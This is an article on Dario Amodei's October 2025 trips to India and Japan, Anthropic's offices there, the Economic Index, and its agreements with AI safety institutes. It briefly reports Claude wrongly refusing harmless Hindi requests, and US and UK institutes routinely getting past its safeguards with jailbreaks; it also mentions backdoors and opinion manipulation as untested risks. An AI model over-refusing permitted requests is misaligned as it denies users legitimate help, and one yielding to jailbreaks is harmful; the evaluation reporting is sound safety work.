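# Dario Amodei's October 2025 visits to India and Japan and Anthropic's expansion in Asia

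## Anthropic, Amodei and the move into Asia before October 2025

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops Claude, a family of AI models and the assistant built on them. In October 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, travelled to India, where the company planned to open an office in Bengaluru. He then went to Tokyo, where Anthropic opened its first Asia-Pacific office and signed an agreement with a Japanese government institute for AI safety. He had spent much of that year warning Americans about the risks of AI.

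Amodei began as a physicist and moved into computational neuroscience before AI research. He worked at Google Brain and then at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, where he was vice president of research and helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3. He left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and five other former OpenAI employees. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, dates the founding to 2020, while the company's page for the *Tokyo Builder Summit* gives 2021. Amodei gave his side of the dispute with OpenAI in *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a public interview in March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy think tank. He said his group expected models to keep improving as developers used more computation and data, and thought OpenAI's leaders were not taking the need for care seriously.

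Anthropic's revenue comes largely from businesses. In September 2025 the company reported run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a year) of over $5 billion, up from $87 million at the start of 2024, and more than 300,000 business customers. Kahn cites forecasts that it would still consume $2.8 billion more cash in 2025 than it took in. Amodei told Kahn that safety remained the company's highest priority and that it also helped sales, because "businesses value trust and reliability".

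### What Amodei had said about risk and government

At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said he was 70 or 80 percent confident that within two to four years AI would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields and do any work a person can do on a computer. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He argued that anyone faced with such a country would ask who controls it, who might misuse it and what it intends. Developers grow these systems more than they build them, so he thought it unsafe to assume that they will do what their designers want. He called such a failure a possible threat to all of humanity, though he conceded that the evidence was still speculative.

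Amodei described misuse as the nearer danger. Anthropic's responsible scaling policy requires stricter safeguards for more capable models. At the policy's third level, a model could guide an unskilled person through work on biological weapons that would otherwise require a doctorate in virology. Amodei thought Anthropic's models might reach that level during 2025.

Amodei told CFR that although company researchers and government institutes test a model before release, "there's no way to be sure" what it can do until a million people use it. He still wanted the US government to keep testing models. He thought the American AI Safety Institute was "probably misnamed" because its actual job was measuring national security risks, and he did not mind which agency did this or under what name.

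He was much less conciliatory about competition between states. He called export controls on advanced chips the most important policy for American national security, and said that whoever dominated AI would have military and economic dominance everywhere. He thought laws might restrain companies in the United States and its democratic allies. He supported talks with China but doubted they would slow either side, except perhaps on the narrow problem of AI systems acting on their own. He also wanted data centres in the United States or allied countries. Without naming any places, he opposed putting them anywhere with "divided loyalties" that might one day side with China.

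Amodei put numbers on his warning about jobs two months later, in a 28 May 2025 interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. He said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10-20% within one to five years. He said AI producers had a duty to be honest about this, and suggested a "token tax" that would send perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue from model use to the government for redistribution. He acknowledged the common objection that he was hyping his own product, and asked sceptics to consider what would follow if the warnings were right.

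He repeated the forecast on 17 September at a summit in Washington. HCAMag's *Anthropic CEO continues to sound alarm over AI's threat to jobs* (2025) quotes him as saying that it might come faster or slower, or that something quite different might happen. Critics pointed to what current AI could not do, whereas he based his "one to five years" on where the technology was heading and how quickly society would adopt it. This was a judgement about a trend, and the quoted remarks included no calculation to support it. He expected that the government would have to provide for people during the transition, and again suggested taxing AI companies. The White House economic adviser Jacob Helberg, whom Axios' *Washington's next big debate* (2025) also quotes, replied that such thinking underestimates the resourcefulness of workers and private firms.

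At the same event, Amodei was asked how likely disaster was, and he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go really well. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) treats the first figure as the chance that AI destroys humanity, though his own phrase was less specific. According to Axios (2025), he also attacked the Trump administration's willingness to let American companies sell chips to China, calling it "mortgaging our future as a country".

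Remarks like these hurt Amodei's standing in Washington. Kahn notes that in September he was absent from a White House dinner for technology leaders and from the group of chief executives who accompanied President Trump to Britain. He therefore arrived in Asia a few weeks later as the head of an American company that was not much favoured by its own government.

Fortune (2026) reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, had found no material rise in US unemployment from AI. The early end of the range in Amodei's jobs forecast has passed without the predicted effect, but the five-year end falls in 2030, so the forecast can still come true.

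Much of what Amodei asked for, above all the chip controls, could come only from the US government. But other governments could help test models and measure their effect on work, and Britain was already doing both.

### Safety institutes, evaluations and the agreements with Washington and London

An AI safety institute is a public body that studies and tests AI systems for risk. According to Meyer's *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (2025), the British government announced one in 2023 to deal with dangers such as AI-assisted chemical or biological weapons and the loss of human control over a superintelligent system. The American institute grew out of a 2023 executive order and was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Department of Commerce. In the spring of 2024 the two governments agreed that their institutes would develop tests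 together, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. Both institutes later dropped the word "safety" from their names, and are now the AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States.

Anthropic worked with the British institute first. In a post reproduced in TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said that the institute had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release in June 2024. A memorandum with the American institute followed on 29 August 2024, along with a matching one for OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the American institute would receive access to major new models before and after their public release, and would work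 with its British partner to suggest safety improvements. The announcement did not mention any power to hold back a release.

The first joint exercise on an Anthropic model shows what an evaluation involves. The two institutes examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before it went on sale on 22 October 2024, gave Anthropic their findings before the release, and published a summary on 19 November. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes four techniques:

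- Testers put questions with known answers to the model and graded the replies, mostly with the help of another model.
- They gave it software tools and a task in a virtual environment, and let it work until it succeeded or ran out of steps.
- Scientific experts watched it operate and probed its weaknesses.
- Machine-learning specialists tried to trick it into answering malicious requests, a practice known as red teaming.

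For comparison the institutes ran the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview.

| Test | Institute | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges, share solved | US | 32.5% | 35% |
| "Apprentice"-level cybersecurity tasks, share solved | UK | 36% | 29% |
| Improving a machine-learning model, where 100% is the best human result | US | 57% | 48% |
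| Software engineering tasks, share solved | UK | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning tasks, share solved | UK | 47% | 35% |

The smaller gaps may be noise, as the institutes warned. In biology, the American testers found that the model performed about as well as its rivals. It scored well below human experts on most multiple-choice research questions, but sometimes beat them when the testers gave it bioinformatics tools. The British institute did not publish its biology results.

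American testers tested the model's safeguards with publicly available jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to answer requests it should refuse), and most of the jailbreaks worked. The British team also used jailbreaks of its own and could routinely get past the safeguards. Both institutes noted that earlier research had found the same weakness in other AI systems, and they called all their results preliminary because they had limited time and resources. The company and the government can learn about a model from such an evaluation, but it does not certify that the model is safe.

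Britain then extended its relationship with Anthropic beyond testing. On 13 February 2025 Amodei and the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, signed the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025). Most of the text concerns economic opportunities in online public services, scientific research, support for start-ups and the supply chain for advanced AI. One clause continues the joint research with the security institute. The memorandum is voluntary and not legally binding, and it leaves future government purchases open. Meyer reported it together with a change in Britain's approach to AI safety.

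The testing continued under the new names. According to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported in October 2025 that they had worked voluntarily with the British and American bodies to find weaknesses in the companies' safeguards. Japan's institute also became an Anthropic partner on 29 October, the date given in Japan AISI's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025).

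### The Anthropic Economic Index

The British memorandum also lists the Anthropic Economic Index as a resource for the government. Anthropic took most of the figures it used to explain its move into Asia from this index, a series of reports on where people use Claude and for what tasks. Anthropic's staff produce the reports from the company's own records. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* of 15 September 2025 (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) was the first edition with a breakdown by country. It draws on a million conversations from Claude.ai, the consumer service, and a large sample of business traffic, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Study Tracks AI Adoption Across Countries, Industries* (2025).

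The index ranks countries in two ways, and India ranks high in only one. By share of all Claude.ai use, the United States led with 21.6%, followed by India, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to figures Anthropic published with the report. The second measure divides a country's share of use by its share of the working-age population, so a score of 1 means that use is proportional to population. In Anthropic's report, Singapore scored 4.6 and India scored 0.27, which is about a quarter of the use that India's working-age population would predict.

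Anthropic has published the dataset, so outsiders can reanalyze the numbers, but only the company can see the underlying conversations. The index covers one company's product and does not measure AI use in general. Its country rankings are based on use of Claude.ai, not revenue, most of which Anthropic earns from businesses.

### First steps in Tokyo, and OpenAI's head start

News of the Tokyo office came in June 2025. *Anthropic will establish its first Asian office in Tokyo this fall*, a report by the trade blog mashdigi drawing on the newspaper Nikkei, said that Anthropic would set up a Japanese legal entity in the autumn and begin selling directly, after previously relying on Amazon and Google to market Claude in Japan.

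In August the company appointed Hidetoshi Tojo as Head of Japan. He had built up the data company Snowflake's Japanese business and led teams at Google Cloud and Microsoft. In Anthropic's announcement, Tojo said that Japanese companies were rapidly embracing generative AI and wanted it to be safe and trustworthy. Amodei cited the online retailer Rakuten, the consultancy NRI and the electronics maker Panasonic as existing customers. The company planned to hire local staff over the following year and hoped to build closer ties from Tokyo with policymakers, among others. The mashdigi report, however, cites the consultancy PwC Japan for the view that Japanese firms were more conservative in using generative AI than American, Chinese or British ones, which would leave Anthropic many potential customers but slow its sales.

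By late September Anthropic had expanded its plans. It said it would triple its international workforce and grow its applied AI team fivefold within the year, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to triple international workforce as AI models drive growth outside US* (2025). Its main argument was that nearly 80% of consumer use came from outside the United States, which is consistent with the 21.6% American share in the index. It also planned to hire country heads for India, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and New Zealand.

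OpenAI had moved first in both countries Amodei was about to visit. It opened its Tokyo office in April 2024, a year and a half before Anthropic did, and for both companies it was the first office in Asia. OpenAI (2024) gave much the same reasons as Anthropic would later. It promised to work with the Japanese government on safe AI tools, praised Japan's leadership of the Hiroshima AI Process (a set of voluntary international principles for advanced AI), and offered local businesses a version of GPT-4 tuned for Japanese. It also named Rakuten as a customer, so at least one of Anthropic's showcase clients in Japan had bought from both companies.

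Anthropic was closer behind OpenAI in India. OpenAI announced on 22 August 2025 that it would open an office in New Delhi by the end of the year and had already set up an Indian entity, according to The Federal's *OpenAI to open first India office in New Delhi this year*. India was the second-largest market for both ChatGPT and Claude. Yet OpenAI had only one employee in the country, Pragya Misra, who handled public policy and partnerships, according to Entrepreneur India's *OpenAI to Open First India Office in New Delhi* (2025). Anthropic's plan to open a Bengaluru office in early 2026 followed within two months. Open Magazine reported Anthropic's move in *After OpenAI, Anthropic to set up India office*.

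## India, October 2025: the Bengaluru plan and the meeting with Modi

Anthropic announced a plan to open an office in early 2026 in Bengaluru, the centre of India's software industry. NDTV's *PM Modi Meets Anthropic Chief Dario Amodei, Discusses AI's Use* dates the announcement to 8 October 2025. Amodei was already in India at the time, and Anthropic said he was there to meet public officials and business partners.

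TechCrunch had reported the plan a day earlier, along with a possible deal. Citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, it said Amodei would go to Mumbai to meet Mukesh Ambani, whose Reliance Industries is India's most valuable company and the parent of Jio, the country's largest telecom operator. According to the TechCrunch text reposted in APH Networks' *Anthropic plans to open India office, eyes tie-up with billionaire Ambani*, Anthropic and Reliance had been discussing for some time how to widen access to Claude in India. Business Today's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei visits India to open Bengaluru office* (2025) credits TechCrunch for the same story, so it is not independent confirmation.

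A few days later, Inc42's *PM Modi Meets Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* still described the Ambani meeting as expected. Neither Anthropic nor Reliance appears to have confirmed that it took place. Reliance was not among the Indian partners Anthropic named when it opened the office in February 2026, and any talks between the two companies had produced no announced deal by then.

A private dinner in Bengaluru on 10 October is better documented. The host was Nandan Nilekani, co-founder of the IT services company Infosys and architect of Aadhaar, India's digital identity system. Storyboard18's *Inside Nandan Nilekani’s Koramangala dinner for Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2025) puts attendance at 35 to 40 people. The guests included Rishad Premji, chairman of the IT services company Wipro; Kunal Shah, whose company CRED was already an Anthropic customer; and Vivek Raghavan of Sarvam AI, an Indian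 developer of language models. Free Press Journal's *AI will enhance Indian IT sector, not erase it* adds that Amodei met major IT conglomerates and industrial groups during the October trip. On Saturday 11 October, he met Prime Minister Narendra Modi in New Delhi.

### Amodei's reasons for choosing India

Amodei gave his reasons in a statement in Anthropic's announcement. The first was "the scale of its technical talent", which has the most evidence behind it. Guillaume Princen, an Anthropic executive, said at a developer event in Bengaluru that about half of Claude use in India was technical, compared with about 30% worldwide. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Is Now Claude’s No. 2 Market and Its Most Technical* reports these figures along with India's share of all Claude use, which was 7.2% in September 2025, a third of the American share. If these figures cover the same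 conversations, India accounted for about 12% of Claude's technical use worldwide. However, they cover only people who already use Claude, so they measure the country's talent only indirectly.

His next reason was the Indian government's commitment to bringing the benefits of AI to "all areas of society, not just concentrated pockets". The announcement cites no programme, budget or law as evidence of that commitment. Judging by Anthropic's own data, Claude had not yet spread that widely in India, since use was low for the size of the population and half of it was technical work.

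Amodei also saw "deep alignment" between Anthropic's mission and the problems India was working on. One was deploying AI across many languages, a real difficulty for AI developers that Anthropic was already working on. Another was "building frameworks for responsible governance", but he named no framework, and the announcement included no Indian equivalent of the company's model-testing agreements in Washington and London.

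Finally, he predicted that India would have a central role in how AI develops "globally and democratically". India's size makes a large role plausible, but he did not explain "democratically", which could be read in two ways. At the Council on Foreign Relations he had talked about democracies as a bloc that should stay ahead of China, and India could belong to such a bloc. But in the Indian statement he went on to speak of AI that "serves everyone", which sounds more like a hope for wide access.

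### The commercial case

Anthropic gave its commercial reasons in more detail. India ranked second in consumer use of Claude, and Indians used it disproportionately for programming tasks such as designing mobile interfaces and debugging web applications. CRED relied on Claude for critical coding work. Paul Smith, the chief commercial officer, said Indian companies were looking for models they could trust. Amodei had similarly argued that safety helped sales. Outlook Business' *After OpenAI and Google, Anthropic Plans India Foray with B'luru Office* also links the expansion to partnerships with IBM and Deloitte, two large suppliers of technology and advice to businesses.

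Anthropic's largest opportunity in India was the IT services industry, which writes and maintains software for clients abroad. Its October announcement said Claude could "dramatically accelerate growth" there but did not mention possible job losses. The industry employs many junior programmers, and in May Amodei had told Axios that technology was among the sectors where entry-level jobs could disappear. He had also told AI companies and governments to stop "sugar-coating" the prospect. Both predictions could come true, since an IT company might win more work with cheaper software and still hire fewer graduates.

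At his meeting with Modi, Amodei also reported that use of Claude Code in India had risen fivefold since June. Anthropic did not publish the starting number, so the increase does not show how widely Claude Code was used there. The company also did not specify whether "use" meant users, sessions, volume of text or spending.

The starting date makes the figure even harder to interpret. Anthropic had released Claude Code only in May, and almost any successful product has a small base a month after launch. Worldwide use grew more than tenfold in the first three months. If use doubled in the first month, a tenfold rise since May would be a fivefold rise since June, the same as India's but over a shorter period. India's growth could therefore have been at, above or below the global rate. India's 7.2% share of Claude use is a better indication of how much Claude is used there, though it covers only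 Claude.ai.

### Two accounts of the meeting with Modi

Amodei described the meeting in a short post on X, which Deccan Herald's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei meets PM Modi, discusses AI and its future* reproduces. He mentioned the expansion and the fivefold rise, then wrote that India's use of AI in education, healthcare and agriculture for over a billion people would be "essential in shaping the future of AI". He did not mention safety, responsibility or regulation.

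The government's account on the prime minister's official website (PMINDIA, 2025) gives the same fivefold figure and the same three sectors. The figure presumably came from Anthropic, so the government statement does not independently confirm it. According to PMINDIA, Modi highlighted India's "talented youth" and their potential to advance "human-centric and responsible" AI, and expected the partnership to strengthen India's AI capabilities. Amodei, according to the same account, praised India's "proactive approach to AI policy" and its use of technology for inclusive growth, though his own post contains neither compliment.

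Modi wrote on X that India's technology companies and young people were already driving innovation that was human-centric and "responsible", and that he looked forward to working with Anthropic on "growth across key sectors". Amodei, whose company is known for its warnings about AI, did not use the word "responsible" in his post and wrote about adoption. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Meets PM Modi, Discusses India’s Role* (2025), an IANS report in Free Press Journal, presents responsibility as the subject of the whole meeting, but neither man's post supports that.

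Neither account mentions job losses, misuse, the testing of models or the loss of human control. Amodei also does not appear to have given an on-record interview or a public speech on these subjects during the week. The closest reported discussion was at the Nilekani dinner. The guests declined to share details, but Storyboard18 attributes an outline of the conversation to attendees. It covered AI's "disruptive potential" and the productivity gains it promised in healthcare and education. Amodei also explained Anthropic's focus on business customers partly as a matter of safety, though no direct quotation from him is available.

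Less than a month earlier, in Washington, Amodei had put the chance of disaster at 25%. The public record from India contains only general phrases about responsibility and trust. He may have been franker in private, and official notices of courtesy meetings seldom include bad news. Still, India had as much reason as the United States to hear the jobs forecast. Amodei took a question about Indian IT jobs when he returned to Bengaluru in February 2026. According to Free Press Journal, he offered neither flat reassurance nor a dire warning, and admitted that AI's long-term course was a challenge for everyone.

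### The promise on Indian languages

The most concrete promise of the visit was to improve Claude's performance in Indian languages. Anthropic said in October that Claude already supported the major ones and would soon perform better in Hindi and "nearly a dozen" others, including Bengali, Marathi, Telugu, Tamil, Punjabi, Gujarati, Kannada, Malayalam and Urdu. The company expected the improvement to help public bodies adopt Claude and to give more Indians access to AI.

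Anthropic (2026) described the work behind this promise when it opened the office in February. A model learns a language from the text in its training data, and developers have much more text in English than in languages such as Kannada. The company had therefore collected better and more representative training data in the ten languages it had named in October. It had started around August 2025, so the work was already under way when it made the promise. Anthropic said the effort had improved its models but gave no figures in the announcement.

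Some figures exist elsewhere. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a documentation page, lists results on Global-MMLU, a version of a widely used knowledge test in 42 languages. It expresses each score as a percentage of the same model's score in English. By November 2026 the range across four current models was as follows:

| Model | Hindi | Bengali | Spanish, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.8% |
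| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.2% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.5% | 97.2% | 99.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 96.6% | 95.4% | 98.1% |

The strongest model has almost closed the gap on this test. The page has no scores for the other eight languages, and the table doesn't show the effect of the new training data alone, because the models have also improved in other ways.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a technical report from February 2026, was the first in which the company measured the accuracy gap between English and several low-resource languages (those with little text available for training). It also has a section on MILU, a benchmark for Indian languages. In the card's safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded harmlessly to 99.80% of Hindi requests that broke Anthropic's rules, up from 97.87% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But it wrongly refused 0.94% of harmless Hindi requests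 on sensitive topics, up from 0.13% for the older model. In English, the new model wrongly refused 0.21% of such requests. Anthropic considered the variation between languages minor, and warned that changes to the tests could affect comparisons with earlier models.

Knowledge tests and refusal rates leave out much of what an Indian user might need. The Collective Intelligence Project, which involves the public in evaluating AI, gives an example in *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit*. A woman writes in a mix of Hindi and English that her husband sometimes hits her. She wants to be safe but does not want to send him to jail. A chatbot answers in English, correctly cites domestic violence law and advises her to file a complaint. A better reply, based on a helpline counsellor's experience, would offer her a confidential conversation in her own language.

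Anthropic said in February 2026 that it was building tests of this kind with the Collective Intelligence Project and Karya, an Indian company that pays people in low-income communities to produce language data. The tests would cover locally relevant tasks in fields such as agriculture and law, with help from experts at Indian nonprofits, and Anthropic intended to let others use them. A month earlier, the Collective Intelligence Project had said it would launch "benchmarks with Anthropic" at the February summit in New Delhi, but Anthropic's 16 February announcement described the tests as still being built. There was no sign of a public release by early December 2026, although Open's *The Indianisation of Anthropic* quotes the company's India head, Irina Ghose, on Claude's "strong performance in Indian languages".

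Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project published a related benchmark, *Samiksha*, with Microsoft Research India. Bhat, Hamna and colleagues interviewed 14 civil society organisations about the questions people ask, then paid native speakers to write 23,785 queries on health, law, education and finance. The queries are in 11 languages, counting Indian English, and cover all of Anthropic's ten languages except Urdu. The researchers generated answers with 17 models, and native speakers rated 14 of them on content, language, trustworthiness and local knowledge.

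The ratings are a reason for caution about the near-perfect scores on knowledge tests. OpenAI's GPT-5 finished last of the 14 models, at about 2.43 on a scale from 1 to 3, while an open model from China's Qwen family led with 2.68. The models differed most on the local knowledge criterion. The overall differences are small, though, and the raters scored answers on trust rather than correctness, which non-experts had struggled to judge. Bhat and colleagues did not test Claude. They chose open-source models, with GPT-5 the only exception, to keep the questions from leaking to developers.

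## Tokyo, October 2025: the office, the speeches and the agreement with the AI Safety Institute

Amodei was in Tokyo by 28 October, seventeen days after he met Modi. Anthropic was opening its Tokyo office that week, and a government body was ready to sign an agreement with it. The company's Bengaluru office was still only a plan.

The visit's public events began with the Tokyo Builder Summit, an invitation-only event for software developers and founders. Anthropic scheduled a 75-minute keynote and conversation with Amodei and his co-founder Ben Mann, followed by workshops on AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own). The company later said it had met more than 150 start-ups and founders there.

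On 29 October Amodei met Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, who had taken office the week before, and signed a Memorandum of Cooperation with the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI). Anthropic says he also addressed a digital policy committee of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) that week, but does not give the date or describe what he said. Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Opens First APAC Office in Tokyo* (2025), which relays a post by Anthropic, also reports a meeting with the digital minister, Matsumoto.

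Anthropic streamed the keynote live, but no transcript is readily available for it, for the LDP address, or for any press interview Amodei gave on the trip. His only accessible remarks from Tokyo are a short statement in Anthropic's announcement. The statement does not mention risk, though he may have spoken about it at length in the keynote, the LDP address or both.

In that statement Amodei said that technology and human progress "are not in tension, but advance together". He called this a "Japanese notion of the purpose of technology", said it was central to Anthropic, and gave it as the reason the company saw Japan as a vital hub for its business.

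This is at best half of what Amodei had been saying that year. He had also warned of high unemployment and possible disaster. He may well think that technology and progress advance together if people manage the dangers, but he left out that condition in Tokyo.

The principle is also a weak explanation for choosing Japan. Amodei cited no Japanese thinker, policy or survey for it, and earlier that month he had found "deep alignment" between Anthropic's mission and India. The commercial reasons are easier to check. Japan had the world's fourth-largest share of Claude.ai use, and several large Japanese companies were already customers. Anthropic also said its run-rate revenue in Asia-Pacific had grown more than tenfold in a year, but gave no starting figure and no separate figure for Japan.

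### What Takaichi asked for

The Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Courtesy Call from Anthropic CEO Amodei* (2025) confirms the meeting in one sentence. Japan's Cabinet Office's *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応（AISIの機能強化、AIサミットについて）*, a set of slides from January 2026 mainly about strengthening J-AISI, gives a fuller account. The minister for AI, Onoda, and J-AISI's director, Akiko Murakami, also attended. Takaichi thanked Amodei for Anthropic's cooperation with J-AISI on safety, its help with the use of AI in government, and its support for start-ups. She then said she hoped for further investment, such as a development base in Japan.

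Anthropic's announcement neither mentions the request nor promises a development base, which would presumably employ people to build models or products. The company described its Tokyo team as working alongside partners in industry, government and culture, and reports from June had presented the office as a way to sell directly to Japanese customers. A year later the company was recruiting a Tokyo-based manager to help bring computing sites into operation, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Compute Country Lead, Japan for Multi-Gigawatt Remit*. Data centres would count as investment, but they can run without model developers nearby.

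Takaichi's thanks are also vague about the Japanese government's own use of AI and about start-ups. None of the accounts explains what Anthropic had agreed to do in either area, and neither appears in the published summaries of the memorandum.

### Does Japan use AI to assist people?

Anthropic presented Japan as a country that uses AI to help workers rather than replace them. It said Japan ranked in the top 25% of countries for AI adoption in the company's Economic Index, and people there used AI mainly for work such as academic research, writing and editing documents. Hidetoshi Tojo, the head of Anthropic's Japanese business, said the country confirmed the company's belief that the most successful deployments "enhance human capabilities rather than replace them".

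The Japanese government's own picture is much less flattering. Saito (齊藤, 2026), in *AISIへの期待*, a presentation from the Cabinet Office's AI policy office, calls Japan's use of AI "markedly low". It cites surveys by the communications ministry, which found the following for 2024:

| Country | Individuals using generative AI | Companies using it for work |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 27% | 55% |
| Germany | 60% | 90% |
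| United States | 70% | 91% |
| China | 81% | 96% |

Japan can rank in the top quarter of all countries and still trail far behind three large economies. The index also measures how much people use Claude, while the surveys count how many people use any generative AI, so a small group of heavy users could raise Japan's rank even if most of the population used no generative AI. Japanese use was also growing quickly, from 9% of individuals in 2023, and may have risen a good deal by the time Amodei arrived.

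The claim about assistance is harder to assess because Anthropic's announcement gives no figure for it. A list of common tasks is not enough to test it, since someone who edits a document with Claude is still involved in the work, but the employer may need fewer editors. The index's country data also cover only Claude.ai, so they provide little information about the companies that decide how many people to hire.

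The customer examples in the same announcement, however, are cases of handing work over to a machine, even if people choose the project and check the result. Rakuten was using Claude for "autonomous coding projects", and Classmethod, a company that helps businesses move to cloud computing, reported that Claude Code had generated 99% of the code in a recent project.

All the results are the customers' own claims, published by Anthropic, which sells to them. Classmethod reported a tenfold gain in productivity, and Nomura Research Institute said document analysis now took minutes instead of hours with no loss of precision. The announcement does not explain how either company measured this. Classmethod's 99% figure comes from one project, and the share of code that a model writes does not show how long people spent specifying, reviewing and correcting it. The examples are good evidence that large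 Japanese companies were using Claude for serious work, but they do not reliably show how much the companies gained.

### The Memorandum of Cooperation

J-AISI, the Cabinet Office and Anthropic each published a summary of the memorandum. The summaries describe the same general purpose but different levels of commitment.

| Subject | Japan AISI | Japan's Cabinet Office | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
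| Evaluation methods | Exchange information and best practices on how companies can evaluate capabilities, limitations and risks | Share information and best practices on evaluating models | Collaborate on evaluation methodologies |
| Tools and benchmarks | Support collaboration on exploring tools and benchmarks that work internationally | Develop tools and benchmarks for assessing capabilities and risks | No mention |
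| Trends | Continue to exchange views on trends and future technology | Exchange views on trends and future technology | Monitor emerging trends |

The exchange of methods is the most certain part of the agreement because all three summaries mention it. For example, Anthropic could explain how it tests a model for dangerous abilities, and J-AISI could share its red-teaming guides or its experience with testing in several languages. This needs little money or equipment, and neither side has to hand over a model.

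The Cabinet Office describes joint development of tools and benchmarks, which would produce something others could use. In its English summary, J-AISI promises only to support "exploration", while in its Japanese summary it refers to considering common standards that could apply internationally. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring method, but a standard would also need agreement on what developers should test or what result is good enough.

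Talks about trends commit the two sides to the least. They could still help a government that wants to know what the next models will be able to do, depending on how much Anthropic discloses.

None of the summaries mentions J-AISI getting access to models before their release, or states whether the memorandum is binding. The full text might cover both points, but the American institute's 2024 announcement mentioned access prominently, and J-AISI would have had good reason to publicise the same right. The published evidence suggests that the Japanese agreement was much more modest than Anthropic's work with the American and British institutes, although Anthropic presented them alongside each other.

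Later Japanese documents support this reading. In December 2025 an LDP subcommittee on AI urged that J-AISI become a body that developers worldwide would commission to evaluate frontier models before launch. The subcommittee belongs to the party's digital headquarters, probably the organisation Amodei had addressed. The Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a plan dated 7 April, lists evaluating the new products of companies that have signed a memorandum as future work. J-AISI therefore does not seem to have been testing new Claude models under the agreement in its first five months.

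### Joining the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group

Anthropic also joined the Friends Group of the Hiroshima AI Process during the visit. Japan started the process during its G7 presidency in May 2023, and that December the G7 leaders approved a framework containing guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Anthropic says it signed up to the framework that year. Since February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has run a system for developers to report how they follow the code.

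It is unclear what the Friends Group adds for a company. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026) describes it as a voluntary framework of supporting countries, and the Cabinet Office counts 56 participating countries and regions. Anthropic did not explain in what capacity a company joins or whether joining gave it any new duties. The code and the reporting system give developers specific things to do, so they matter more for safety than membership of the group does. But the Japanese government hopes to increase its international standing by spreading the Hiroshima process, and the support of a leading American developer helped with that while requiring almost nothing of Anthropic.

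### What J-AISI could do with the agreement

J-AISI is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. A dozen ministries and agencies and five research or technical organisations take part in J-AISI's governance. Murakami runs it and is also an executive at the insurance group Sompo.

According to January 2026 slides from Japan's Cabinet Office, J-AISI had 31 staff, including people who split their time with other organisations, and had received 380 million yen in the previous supplementary budget. Its British counterpart had more than 200 staff, about 90 of them specialists, and had started with £100 million (about 20 billion yen). It also had privileged access to leading models and priority use of computing power.

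As a result, according to the Cabinet Office, J-AISI had produced guides for companies but could not build evaluation tools or carry out evaluations itself. It relied on national research institutes but could not direct them, and had recently begun paying private companies such as NEC to develop tools that it released under its own name. It did not examine whether models contained backdoors (hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off) or whether someone could deliberately make them malfunction or manipulate people's opinions. In *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), the economy ministry (METI) agreed that J-AISI had too few people and too little money.

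The Japan AI Safety Institute's own *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) shows somewhat more activity. J-AISI released an open-source evaluation tool and dataset in September 2025 and took part in testing exercises with institutes from other countries. The Cabinet Office credits it with leading the international network's work on joint testing. J-AISI thus knew enough to discuss methods with Anthropic, even if it could not fully examine a frontier model.

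The American institute had only about 30 people in 2024, according to the Cabinet Office, roughly as many as J-AISI, yet it helped test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release that year. It had an access agreement with Anthropic and a British partner with more resources, and it was part of NIST, an agency with long experience of measurement. Hiring more people would help J-AISI, but it would also need computing power, access to models and a secure place to test them.

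Security may be especially difficult. The Japan AI Safety Institute calls itself a "virtual organization" whose members work under different information management policies, with several layers of governance that make quick responses hard. A developer could reasonably hesitate to give it an unreleased model or details of the model's weaknesses. The Cabinet Office's April plan proposes using Japan's security clearance system to control sensitive information.

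### The order to expand

On 19 December 2025 Takaichi ordered the government to strengthen J-AISI drastically, aiming for 200 staff, on a par with Britain. The same day, the LDP subcommittee proposed 60 staff as a first step, secondments from every ministry, and salaries above the usual civil service level. The government's AI Basic Plan of 23 December called for doubling the staff immediately and using the size of the British institute as a benchmark, as quoted in Saito (齊藤, 2026), *ベンチマーク構築プロジェクトへの期待*.

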